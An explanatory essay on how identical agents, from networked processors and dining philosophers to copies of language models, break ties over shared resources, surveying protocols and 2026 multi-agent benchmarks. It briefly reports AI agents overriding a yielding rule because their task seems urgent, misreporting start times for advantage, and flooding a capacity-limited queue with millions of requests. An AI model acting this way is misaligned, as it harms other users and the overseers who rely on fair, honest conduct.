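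Whether a procedure exists also depends on how the processors are connected. Kranakis (1996), in *Symmetry and Computability in Anonymous Networks*, reports that Angluin found one for networks in which every processor is linked to every other. It doesn't work when all the processors send in step, as in the Freiburg proof, because they stay identical even when fully connected. Two agents that can message each other have the same problem if they always act at the same moment.

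Uneven timing can be enough to separate identical processes. Blanchard and Guerraoui show in *On The Smallest Grain of Salt to Get a Unique Identity* that identical processes can give themselves different numbers if they know how many of them there are and their histories of sending and receiving eventually differ. Arrival order at a file also depends on timing. Two identical coding agents may send their claims simultaneously, but a server that handles one claim at a time still puts one of them first.

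Processors can use random numbers to choose a leader even without relying on timing. In Itai and Rodeh's simplest method, each of the *a* remaining candidates volunteers with probability 1/*a*. If exactly one volunteers, it becomes leader. If several do, only they go on to the next round, and if none does, all the candidates try again. Two processors need two rounds on average, because each round has a 50% chance of producing exactly one volunteer. For large rings, the average rises only to about 2.44 rounds. The processors must know the size of the ring, and Itai and Rodeh show that if they don't, no program can always determine it correctly.

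### The dining philosophers

Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem, which researchers now also give to language models, adds shared resources. Several philosophers sit at a round table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat but can pick up only one at a time. If everyone picks up the left one and waits for the right one, nobody eats, just as four drivers at a crossing can each wait for the car on the right. Agents in a repository could get stuck in the same way if each needs two files.

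A philosopher could put the left chopstick back whenever the right one is missing. But if all of them do this at the same time, they will keep picking up and putting back their left chopsticks forever. Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that every fixed program has a flaw of this kind if the philosophers are identical, start in the same state and have no central authority or common memory.

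In the proof, the philosophers take turns around the table, each making one small step per round. If all are in the same state when a round begins, they all make the same step, such as reaching for the chopstick on the left. No two reach for the same chopstick, so earlier steps don't affect later ones, and all the philosophers are in the same state again when the round ends. If one were eating at that point, all of them would be, which is impossible because neighbours share a chopstick.

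In Lehmann and Rabin's remedy, a hungry philosopher tosses a coin to decide which chopstick to take first, waits until it is free and picks it up. If the other chopstick is free too, the philosopher takes it and eats. If not, the philosopher puts the first one back and tosses again. Sooner or later, two neighbours will each choose to start with the chopstick on the side away from the other, leaving the one between them for second, so one of them has a good chance of getting it and eating.

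Someone at the table eventually eats with probability 1, even if an adversary who has seen every past toss chooses who acts next. Lynch, Saias and Segala proved that if no hungry philosopher waits more than one unit of time for a chance to act, someone eats within 13 units with probability at least 1/8 (cited in PRISM's *Randomised Dining Philosophers*). However, one particular philosopher can go hungry forever while the others eat. Herescu and Palamidessi (2001) also show, in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem*, that the method fails for some arrangements of philosophers and chopsticks.

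### Numbered files and dirty forks

Fixed resource ordering avoids the problem without a coin toss. If five chopsticks are numbered from 1 to 5 and every philosopher picks up the lower-numbered of their two first, four will reach to the same side and the one sitting between 5 and 1 will reach to the other. They can't all wait in a circle, because each would have to hold one chopstick while waiting for a higher-numbered one, and the numbers can't keep rising all the way round. Coding agents could do the same by claiming files in alphabetical order. They would all have the same instruction, but their roles would differ depending on which files they needed.

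A fixed locking order can be inconvenient. *The Drinking Philosophers Problem*, by enomem, describes a program that stores pairs of values in two tables, one for looking them up in each direction. To delete a pair, the programmer would like to lock the forward table first and check whether the pair exists, but has to lock the backward table first because the code that adds pairs does. Similarly, a coding agent that locks files in alphabetical order has to release the later files and start again if it discovers halfway through a job that it needs an earlier one.

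Chandy and Misra, in *The Drinking Philosophers Problem*, wanted a rule that would also give everyone a turn. For that, the difference that decides who goes first must not favour the same agent every time. Their solution replaces the chopsticks with forks that are either clean or dirty:

- A fork becomes dirty when its holder eats with it.
- A hungry philosopher asks the neighbours for any missing forks.
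- A philosopher who has a dirty fork and isn't eating must clean it and hand it over on request.
- A philosopher who has a clean fork may keep it until after the next meal.

A philosopher who has just eaten holds only dirty forks, and so must yield to every neighbour. Suppose agents p, q and r all compete with one another, with priority in that order. Once p has eaten, the order becomes q, r, p, and once q has eaten, it becomes r, p, q, so every agent gets to the top. Priorities can't form a circle, because an agent that has just eaten has priority over nobody. Each agent can work out whether to yield by checking the forks it holds, so it doesn't need to know the whole order.

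This doesn't contradict Lehmann and Rabin, because the philosophers do not all start in the same position. Somebody has to hand out the dirty forks at the start so that the priorities don't run in a circle, as they would if everyone began with the fork on the left. After that, the philosophers can all follow the same instructions. Chandy and Misra calculated in an earlier report, *Preserving Asymmetry by Symmetric Processes and Distributed Fair Conflict Resolution* (1983), that a philosopher with M neighbours needs at most 2M messages per meal.

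The proof assumes that every meal ends. If an agent crashes while it is using a file, its neighbours wait forever. The expiry times on *dibs* claims guard against this, although a claim can also expire while a slow agent is still working.

### Older transactions go first

Databases can settle conflicts between transactions by age. A transaction is a set of changes that must either all take effect or all fail, such as taking money from one account and paying it into another. While it runs, it locks the records it uses. Suppose transaction T1 starts at 10:00:01 and locks account A, and T2 starts at 10:00:02 and locks account B. If T1 then needs B and T2 needs A, both will wait forever unless a rule decides which gives way.

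In 1978 Daniel Rosenkrantz, Richard Stearns and Philip Lewis published two rules that prevent this by comparing starting times:

| | The older asks for what the younger holds | The younger asks for what the older holds |
|---|---|---|
| Wait-die | The older waits | The younger gives up and restarts |
| Wound-wait | The younger gives up and restarts | The younger waits |

Under wait-die, T1 waits for B because it is older. When T2 asks for A, it has to give up, undo its changes and release B. T1 then takes B and finishes, and T2 can run again. Under wound-wait, T2 has to give up as soon as T1 asks for B, so holding the lock doesn't protect it from an older transaction.

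Under either rule, transactions can't end up waiting for each other in a circle. Under wait-die, a transaction waits only for younger ones, so each transaction in a circle would have to be older than the next, and therefore older than itself. Under wound-wait, a transaction waits only for older ones, so a circle is impossible for the same reason.

T2 keeps its original timestamp when it restarts. If it got a new one each time, it would always be among the youngest, and a steady stream of other transactions could keep forcing it to give up. Because it keeps the original, only the limited number of transactions that started before 10:00:02 can make it give up. Once those have finished, T2 is the oldest, and no other transaction can make it give up. Transactions with the same timestamp need a tie-break, and Chandy and Misra suggest using identification numbers.

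Age priority works because a database can undo a half-finished transaction. An AI agent can often restore a file, but it can't unsend an email and may not be able to get a payment back. To use age priority, it would have to secure everything it needs before doing anything irreversible.

### Phones that ask at the same moment

The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) sets up internet calls. Either side can ask to change a call in progress, for instance to add video, and sometimes both ask at once. Under *SIP* (Rosenberg, 2002), a device that is waiting for an answer to its own request must refuse the other's with reply 491, "Request Pending". Both requests then fail, and they would collide again if both devices retried after the same delay.

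Random back-off, in which each side waits for a random time before it retries, usually prevents two sides from repeatedly retrying at the same time. If two devices each pick one of ten delays at random, they choose the same one 10% of the time, and three times in a row only 0.1% of the time. In SIP, the range of the random delay depends on the device's role. The device that created the call's identifier, normally the caller's, waits between 2.1 and 4 seconds, and the other waits between 0 and 2 seconds.

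The two ranges don't overlap, so if both devices start waiting together, the caller's device always retries second. The new requests can still cross on a slow network, because the delays may differ by as little as a tenth of a second. If messages take 0.3 seconds to arrive, the requests cross in about 0.5% of retries, and both sides then pick new delays.

The advantage disappears if a programmer doesn't account for each side's role. A bug report for Asterisk, an open-source telephone system, quotes code that chose from the same five delays regardless of which side had created the identifier. If both phones in a call used that code, they would pick the same delay in a fifth of retries.

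### Polite and impolite browsers

In WebRTC, the technology for calls between web browsers, the "perfect negotiation" pattern makes one browser the polite peer and the other the impolite peer. If their offers to change the call collide, the impolite peer ignores the incoming offer, while the polite peer withdraws its own and accepts the other's. MDN's *Establishing a connection* explains that both sides run the same code and that their roles don't depend on who is calling whom. In Mozilla's version, a single variable determines each side's role and is set to true on one side and false on the other.

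Both sides need to agree on the roles beforehand. BlogGeek.me's *Perfect Negotiation* says that developers typically assign them at the start of a session, based on who began the call or on a coin toss whose result the browsers exchange. Exactly one side must be polite. Two impolite peers would ignore each other's offers, and each would wait for an answer that never came. Two polite peers would each withdraw an offer just as the other accepted it. Mozilla compares this to two friends who start talking at once and both stop to let the other speak, except that computers would repeat this forever.

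The polite peer loses every collision for the whole call, but it gives up almost nothing, because its change is only postponed until the next negotiation, which follows automatically. This arrangement would be harder to defend if each collision were over a contract that only one side could win, since Grafen's desperado effect suggests that a permanent loser has little reason to keep yielding.

### What if both sides claim the same role?

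Interactive Connectivity Establishment (ICE), which WebRTC also uses, handles wrongly assigned roles. Before two devices can exchange sound and video, they need to find a route through their routers and firewalls. Each lists the addresses at which the other might reach it, and they test pairs of these addresses. The controlling device then chooses a pair that works, and the controlled device accepts the choice. Two controlling devices might choose different pairs, while if both were controlled, neither would choose.

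Normally the device that makes the first offer is controlling, as Alvestrand (2019) explains. But both can end up with the same role, for instance when a third party sets up the call. Under the rules in Keranen (2018), in *ICE*, every test message therefore contains the sender's role and a random tie-break number. Suppose that devices A and B both believe that they are controlling, and that A has drawn 700 and B has drawn 300. (The real numbers are far larger.) If B's message arrives first:

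1. B sends A a test message marked "controlling, 300".
2. A is also controlling, so it compares the numbers. Its own is larger, so it keeps its role and replies with error 487, "Role Conflict".
3. B receives the error, switches to the controlled role, draws a new tie-break number and puts the same test back in its queue.
4. B sends the test again, now marked "controlled". A finds no conflict and answers normally.

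If A's message arrives first, B compares the numbers, finds that its own is smaller and switches at once. It then answers the test without sending an error. A ends up controlling in either case. If both devices had started as controlled, A would still have ended up controlling, because the device with the larger number always gets that role.

The procedure also works when the two messages cross. B switches to controlled when it receives A's message, and then receives the error that A sent in reply to B's own message. A device that receives an error must take the role opposite to the one stated in its rejected message. B's message was marked "controlling", so B stays controlled. If an error simply made a device change roles, B would switch back and the conflict would return.

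If A and B had drawn the same number and their messages crossed, each would send the other an error and both would switch to the controlled role. They would still be in conflict, but each would have drawn a new number, and the new numbers would almost certainly settle it.

ICE detects a mistake about roles because each device sends its role to the other before the choice of route depends on it. Ships have no comparable automatic check, since a ship's lights show which way it is heading but not which role its crew thinks it has.

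### What a language model may not provide

These methods assume that every participant follows the procedure exactly. Ordinary programs sometimes don't, as the Asterisk bug shows, but a programmer could trace that mistake to a particular line of code and correct it. A language-model agent that has the rule only as text in its instructions may apply it correctly in one encounter and misapply it in the next. It might also decide that its own task is urgent enough to justify an exception. Chandy and Misra's guarantee would then fail, because a hungry philosopher is sure to eat only if the others always hand over their dirty forks.

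Developers can avoid much of this by leaving the procedure to ordinary software. A lock server can compare timestamps and refuse the second claim, so the model only has to request the file and accept the result. This works as long as the agent has no other way to write to the file. The server can also store each agent's original timestamp, since an agent that restarts with an empty memory may have no record of how long it has been waiting.

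Participants also have to set their identifiers honestly. A database can take timestamps from its own clock, but an agent that reports its own starting time may get it wrong, and its principal would gain if it reported an earlier one. ICE devices authenticate their messages with passwords, which makes it hard for an outsider to forge one but doesn't prove that the sender drew its tie-break number at random. A device that always sent the largest possible number would nearly always get control. Phone makers have little to gain from this because control of the route is worth almost nothing, but agents competing for a scarce time slot would have a reason to cheat.

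A draw can be unfair even when its numbers are random, if a principal can create as many agents as it likes. A principal that enters ten agents against a rival's one will win ten times out of eleven on average. Whoever runs the draw therefore has to limit entries per principal, and should also generate the numbers, because two copies of one model might well pick the same one.

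## Can copies of one model work out who yields?

Copies are agents that run the same underlying model, possibly with different instructions. When two copies want the same file, any reasoning that leads one to go ahead will probably lead the other to do the same. Computer protocols break such ties between identical machines with identifiers, timing or random numbers, which a programmer has to build in. Language models might be able to decide who yields without these, by reasoning about their situation, and several research teams tested this in 2026.

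### How often can copies differ by chance?

Suppose that two copies have the same instructions and the same information, and act at the same moment. Each goes ahead with probability p and otherwise waits. They take different actions if the first goes and the second waits, or the other way round, which happens with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The chance that exactly one copy yields is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals one half. A better prompt given to both copies can't raise the chance above one half, because it can only change p. The chance can easily be much lower. If the model is fairly sure it should go ahead and does so 95% of the time, exactly one copy yields in only 9.5% of meetings, and the two collide in about 90%.

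Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, extend the limit to N agents that each choose one of K targets, where K is at least N. The probability that they all choose different targets is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

The agents reach this maximum if each picks a target uniformly at random. It is 7/8 for two agents and eight targets, and under 4% for five agents and five jobs. The maximum applies to every model, shared prompt and temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Agreement has no such limit, since copies can all pick the same target every time.

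If clashes do little harm, copies can try again. Two copies that each toss a fair coin need two attempts on average, as Itai and Rodeh's volunteers do. That average holds only if the copies' choices are as random as fair coin tosses.

A role removes the limit because it lets the two agents choose with different probabilities. Yuan and colleagues measure the difference with a number δ, the total variation distance. It is 0 if both agents choose each target with the same probability, and 1 if there is no target that both might choose. For two agents,

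- the probability of choosing different targets is at most 1 − (1 − δ)²/K
- the probability of choosing the same target is at most 1 − δ

So two agents can be certain to differ only if δ = 1, and certain to match only if δ = 0. A developer who made one copy permanently bold and the other permanently timid would help them share files, but would hinder them when they had to agree on one meeting time. The agents need a difference they can use in some encounters and ignore in others.

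### Does it help to know that the other agent is a copy?

A copy that knows it is facing another copy might reason that whatever it decides, the other will decide too. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, turn this thought into a definition. Let s be a strategy that both players follow, and let b be their similarity, from 0 to 1. A player who considers switching to another strategy s′ assumes that the other player will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise stick to s. The strategy s is a similarity equilibrium if no switch looks profitable on that assumption:

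u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, bs′ + (1 − b)s) for every s′

Here u(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y, and bs′ + (1 − b)s means playing s′ with probability b and s the rest of the time. When b = 0, the equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. When b = 1, each player expects the other to copy every change, so the equilibrium is whichever strategy gives the highest payoff when both play it.

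Kundu and colleagues apply the idea to Chicken with these payoffs:

| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Go straight | 1 | −10 |

If an independent opponent goes straight with probability g, swerving has an expected payoff of −g and going straight has an expected payoff of (1 − g) − 10g = 1 − 11g. These are equal at g = 0.1, so independent players swerve with probability 0.9.

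Exact copies have the same g. Each gains g(1 − g) from going straight alone, loses the same amount from swerving alone, and loses 10g² from crashes. The first two cancel, leaving −10g², which is highest when g = 0, so exact copies do best by always swerving. For b between 0 and 1, the equilibrium value of g is (1 − b)/(10(1 + b)), or about 3% when b = 0.5.

Always swerving is a good result in this game only because the payoffs don't penalize it. Two players who both swerve get a combined 0, the same total as when one swerves and the other goes straight. Where someone has to go, the copies' best answer in Chicken leads to deadlock. Two drivers who both pull over at a narrow bridge still have to cross, and two agents in a repository that both wait leave the file unedited.

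The definition gives a different answer in the harsher version of the file example, where two agents that both wait get nothing. Exact copies then do best to insist with probability 2/7, the same as the obedient agents without roles. They average about 0.57, compared with 0 for independent players and 2 for agents that go by arrival order. Knowing that the other agent is a copy therefore helps, but much less than having roles does.

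Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should reason this way. Under evidential decision theory, an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose, while under causal decision theory it considers only what its choice causes. In practice, many language models do treat their choices as evidence. Kundu and colleagues had models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The models were told how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, as a percentage. Six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%.

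Five models also played Chicken. They typically swerved 90% of the time without a similarity score and 100% of the time with one. But Claude Haiku 4.5 swerved 70% to 90% of the time at scores below 80%, and Gemma 4 31B never swerved when told that the similarity was 0%. Gemma's rationale was that a completely different opponent would not make the same choice. If two copies of Gemma were both told that the similarity was 0%, they would crash every time.

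Models also rely on such scores too readily. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Kundu and colleagues sometimes told the models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Of the five models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma mostly treated the score as meaningless.

### A label needs a rule to go with it

Yuan and colleagues built DivvyBench to test whether copies of a model can divide work without communicating. Two agents have ten steps to take eight targets, such as balls on a table. At each step, both choose a target at the same time. In the competitive setting, an agent takes its target only if the other chooses a different one. In the cooperative setting, they take a target only if both choose it. A mixed setting has four targets of each kind.

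In the tabletop version, the researchers told one agent that it was the Leader and the other that it was the Follower. At temperature 0, which removes the randomness from a model's output, agents with only these labels completed no competitive episodes, the same as agents with identical prompts. Both looked at the same balls, reached for the same one, collided, reconsidered in the same way and collided again. The labels came with no duties, so an agent could not work out from "Leader" which ball to leave alone.

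A common remedy, known as theory of mind, is to have each agent predict what the other will do and respond to the prediction. Between copies, this tends to move the collision elsewhere. If both agents predict that the other will take the red ball, both reach for the blue one. In the competitive setting, the predictions were right only about 30% of the time, and seeing the other agent's earlier moves did not improve them. Predictions were right more than 90% of the time in the cooperative setting, but agents there did well without predicting anything.

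The researchers' own method, Theory of Scene, adds instructions that both agents share. Each agent has to work out whether the two of them are after the same targets, and whether each target needs one agent or both. If it needs both, they go for the first one in an order that both can derive. If it needs one, each agent takes its share of that order according to its role. The researchers ran 150 episodes per setting with copies of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. These are the success rates for three methods, all of which had the Leader and Follower labels:

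| Method | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Predict the other agent | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

The prompt told the copies to divide targets by role, so the improvement from 71.1% to 99.6% does not show that they invented a right-of-way rule. They still had to fill in details, such as which order to use. Once the prompt had supplied the rest of the rule, being copies became an advantage, because they usually filled in those details the same way.

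The instructions depended on the labels just as much. When the researchers kept the Theory of Scene instructions and changed only the labels, competitive success was as follows:

| What told the agents apart | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% | 12.7% |
| "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| "Leader" and "Follower" | 100% | 99.3% |

The 12.7% success rate is surprisingly low. Two agents that picked at random among the remaining targets would clear all eight within ten steps about 98% of the time, because they can collide six times and still finish. Raising the temperature to 1 didn't help, with success at 11.3%. Sampling from a language model is evidently a poor way to choose at random, since the model keeps favouring the same few options. Random choice would not help in the cooperative setting, though, where the agents have to match.

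Some differences between agents worked as roles by accident. When one agent saw the list of targets in reverse order, competitive success rose from 40.7% to 94.7% for copies that simply took the most useful action, because each started from the top of its own list. Their cooperative success fell from 96.7% to zero for the same reason. Pairing one such agent with one that predicted its partner gave 97.3% competitive success, far more than either kind achieved with its own copy. A developer who tests two agents with slightly different prompts may therefore conclude that they can share work, then find that they can't when both run the same prompt.

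These results come from fairly small open-weight models, and Yuan and colleagues switched off the main model's extended reasoning. They also did not let the agents communicate, which coding agents in a shared repository can usually do.

### Can copies talk their way out?

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers problem, with five copies of a model as the philosophers. At every step, each philosopher can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. The test counts a deadlock as soon as all the forks are taken and nobody has two, even if someone might have put one down later. It also counts episodes in which the philosophers fail to finish their meals within 30 steps.

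The researchers ran 20 or 30 episodes per model, with no messages between philosophers. The deadlock rates were:

| Model | All act at once | One acts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choice of action | 13% | 0% |

There were too few episodes to rank most of the models. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2, for instance, runs from 11% to 47%. But no model had a lower rate than random choice when all players acted at once. Random players, like the coin-tossing philosophers of Lehmann and Rabin, don't keep making the same move as their neighbours.

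The researchers then tried to fix the problem for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest rate. They used 20 episodes for most of the changes:

| Change | Deadlocks | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to vary the timing of grabs at random | 0% | 0.28 |
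| Rule based on seat number | 0% | 0.73 |

Under the last of these, philosophers in even-numbered seats take the right fork first, and those in odd-numbered seats take the left. They all have the same instruction, but their seat numbers give them different duties. This rule produced the most food without any messages, while three rounds of discussion took four to five times as many calls to the model. Zero deadlocks in 20 episodes is still compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%.

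One round of messages probably fails because all five philosophers send their messages at the same time. If they all announce that they will take the left fork, nobody can respond to the clash before acting. With more rounds they can revise their plans, but they will clash again if they all make the same revision. Their revisions have to differ for some reason, such as random variation in what they write or a reference to their seats, and the experiment does not show what made them differ. In the three-round version, the philosophers did what they had announced only 76% of the time.

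Oddly, thinking about the others nearly solved this problem but did much less for agents on DivvyBench. Perhaps a philosopher who expects competition can hold back for a step, and small differences in timing may be enough to let a neighbour eat. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested the instruction on only one model, so it may not work as well for other models.

Claude Opus 4.5, which is now several versions old, failed in a different way. When the philosophers took turns, four of the six kinds of player never deadlocked, since each philosopher could see what the previous one had done. Claude's copies deadlocked in 60% of episodes. In those episodes, about 36% of the copies' actions were waits, compared with 11% for Gemini in its successful episodes. The copies alternated between waiting and grabbing, but none ever held two forks, and none put a fork down before time ran out. One agent's caution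 leaves room for the others, but here all five agents were cautious.

### Larger models and a possible hidden role

The strongest evidence that copies can work out who yields comes from games played only once, without communication. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told each of thirteen models that the other player was running the same model. The paper scores the copies' joint result from −1 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best possible), where 0 matches the worst Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy.

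Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 in nearly every type of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 even in anti-coordination games, in which both players gain by choosing different actions. The other eleven were open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Many did well when both players had to make the same choice, but several, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B, scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination games. In a simple two-action version, where players get 1 each if their choices differ and nothing otherwise, −0.5 would mean that they differed only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if they had tossed coins.

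The commercial models' results are harder to explain. In the simple game, two copies with identical inputs can't score above 0, however many actions there are, because at the Nash equilibrium they already choose differently as often as chance allows. A score close to 1 means they almost always chose differently, so their inputs probably differed in some way.

Player numbers are an obvious way to break the tie between copies. Sinishaw and colleagues write that they queried the two copies "as Players 1 and 2", but they blame the smaller models' failures on the lack of a tie-breaking player index. The paper does not include the prompts, so it is unclear whether each copy knew its number. Even without a number, a payoff table with one player's actions in rows and the other's in columns could have given each copy a role if it knew which side was its own.

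If the models could see their player numbers, the experiment shows that larger models can turn a bare label into a convention such as "Player 1 takes the first action". That would be progress, because DivvyBench's agents failed to do this with the labels Leader and Follower without further instructions. But the researchers would still have supplied the roles, and two coding agents that start from the same prompt may not have any.

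### When copies assume a convention that doesn't exist

Copies might not need a written rule if they all had the same idea of the natural thing to do. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested whether agents can rely on this the first time they meet, without having agreed on anything. (Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with a partner for the first time, with no chance to practise together.)

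In one of their games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, but the pair loses 5 if she does. She can also send a free signal by turning a light on or leaving it off. Signaling would earn them the full 10 if Bob knew what the light meant, but the rules don't define whether "on" means cat or dog. Without a shared convention, the sensible choice is to remove the wall, which guarantees the pair 5.

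Gemini 3 Pro treated cat as the natural meaning of "on", while GPT-5.2 chose dog. Gemini was consistent, so its copies could interpret one another's signals correctly. To test whether other models could do the same, the researchers told each one that it was playing with an identical copy of itself.

This made things worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to only about 5%. In the rest, it turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so the light told Bob nothing. If cats and dogs are equally likely, a pair that relies on this signal and guesses will average 0 instead of 5. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had removed the wall more than 95% of the time when they saw a dog, and their rate dropped to around 50%. The models behaved as if they shared a convention with their copies, but they had no consistent one.

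More capable models are not reliably better at this. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

When agents must decide who yields, wrongly believing that they share a convention may be more dangerous than knowing that they don't. An agent that knows it has no rule can ask, wait or look for a tie-break. But if two copies both think the agent with the more urgent task should obviously go first, and each considers its own task more urgent, both will confidently go ahead.

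Hayler and colleagues propose giving all agents the same short text of general principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. In the cat and dog game, this text led agents to consistently take the safe 5. But Yuan and colleagues tested a version that is badly suited to yielding. It tells agents to reject any action based on an arbitrary convention, meaning one that could just as well have been the other way round. Copies given this advice completed only 57.3% of competitive episodes, fewer than copies that predicted each other.

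Right-of-way rules are arbitrary in that the reverse rule, "last to arrive goes first", would also prevent collisions. An agent that rejects every reversible convention therefore has to reject right-of-way rules too. A shared text can avoid this problem by stating the convention, so that agents can follow it while still refusing to guess at unstated ones.

### Thirty agents and one branch name

Larger groups of copies have the same problem in ordinary work. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of 10 to 80 Claude agents worked for 12 hours to build a fantasy game in a shared repository. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents could talk on a forum.

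In an early version, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a repository) called "mvp-game-loop". This means at least 35% of all possible pairs of agents picked the same name. Branch names are practically unlimited, so in theory nearly all pairs could have differed. As on DivvyBench, the copies fell far short of this limit because they did not spread their choices.

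Anthropic also tried telling the agents which kinds of team to form, or naming one agent as chief executive and telling the rest to take assignments from it. Neither made much difference to the game. Job titles like these don't determine who should wait when two programmers want to change the same file. The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened hundreds of pull requests that often conflicted, and merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Agents that do this don't need to yield as long as the work can be split up. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes.

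When the agents could not avoid sharing, the outcome was sometimes much worse. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent could improve its own chances by sending more requests, but because they all did, none gained an advantage.

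Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. It suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols, though it says this would depend on their instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. A queue could also assign the roles by giving each agent a numbered place when it first asks, so that agents would gain nothing by asking again.

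## What happens when an agent misreads its role?

A numbered queue settles who goes first only if each agent reads its number correctly. Role misperception is an agent's mistaken belief about which role it has. A coding agent might check a list of claims that is a few seconds out of date, or lose track of its role during a long exchange of messages. It can then cause a collision even while following the rule for the role it believes it has.

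### How many mistakes can a rule survive?

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how mistakes affect a yielding rule. It is not an estimate for any real system. Two agents follow the rule "first to arrive goes ahead", and each misreads its role with probability e, independently of the other.

| Who misreads | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | The first goes, the second waits | (1 − e)² |
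| Only the second | Both insist | e(1 − e) |
| Only the first | Both yield | e(1 − e) |
| Both | The second goes, the first waits | e² |

In the last case, the agents swap roles. The wrong agent gets the prize, but exactly one agent goes ahead, so the swap does no harm if both value the prize equally.

With the Hawk-Dove payoffs from earlier (V = 4 and C = 10), a collision gives each agent −3 on average, and every other outcome gives an average of 2. The overall average is therefore

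2[1 − e(1 − e)] − 3e(1 − e) = 2 − 5e(1 − e)

If each agent misreads its role 10% of the time, 9% of meetings end in a collision and the average payoff is 1.55. At 20%, collisions rise to 16% and the average payoff falls to 1.2, which is what agents earn without any roles. At higher error rates, the agents would do better if they all abandoned the rule.

No single agent gains by abandoning the rule, though. Suppose an agent believes it was first. The other agent will also think it was first only if exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e). Insisting is better than yielding as long as the other agent insists less than 40% of the time, so the agent should act on its belief until the error rate e reaches about 0.28. An agent that believes it was second expects the other to insist at least half the time, which is above that threshold, so it should always wait.

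When agents misread their roles between 20% and 28% of the time, they can be stuck with a rule that leaves them worse off than having no rule. At e = 0.25, they average about 1.06. A single agent that ignored its role and insisted 40% of the time would get only 0.8, because the others would still insist in half of their meetings.

The average payoff is lowest, at 1.0, when agents misread their roles about 28% of the time. Above that rate, an agent that believes it was first does better by sometimes yielding. At 50%, the role test is no better than a coin toss, so the agents are back to playing without roles and average 1.2. A poor role test can therefore leave agents worse off than having no roles at all, because they still trust it enough to fight.

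*Evolution and mixed strategies* reaches a related result in a more general model, where payoffs also vary slightly between encounters. If these variations matter and agents often misidentify their roles, behaviour close to random insisting is likely to persist, because switching is beneficial only if a large group switches together. Such behaviour is unlikely to last if agents identify their roles precisely and payoffs hardly vary.

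So far, two agents that both wait still share the prize. If a deadlock is worth 0 instead, the average becomes 2 − 7e(1 − e). Here are both versions, assuming that every agent acts on the role it believes it has:

| Error rate | Collisions | Deadlocks | Average if a deadlock is worth 2 | Average if it is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 1.76 | 1.67 |
| 10% | 9% | 9% | 1.55 | 1.37 |
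| 20% | 16% | 16% | 1.20 | 0.88 |
| 30% | 21% | 21% | 0.95 | 0.53 |

Mistakes do more harm in the harsher version, but so does having no rule. Self-interested agents without roles average 0 there, so even a very unreliable role test is an improvement. Obedient agents that all insist with the best fixed probability average 0.57, and the rule does better than that until e reaches about 0.29.

The incentive to break the rule also shifts to the agent that believes it was second. An agent that believes it was first should now always insist. One that believes it was second should wait only while e is below about 0.31, because above that the other agent holds back so often that going ahead is worth the risk.

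### Shared mistakes and self-serving ones

The model assumes that the two agents make their mistakes independently. If both read the same faulty record, they will tend to be wrong together. Let ρ be the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if the agents are always right or wrong together. The average payoff in the milder version becomes

2 − 5(1 − ρ)e(1 − e)

At ρ = 1, there are no collisions or deadlocks, whatever the error rate. If a server records two claims in the wrong order, both agents read the same wrong order and swap roles. The agent that claimed first unfairly loses its turn, but the file is safe.

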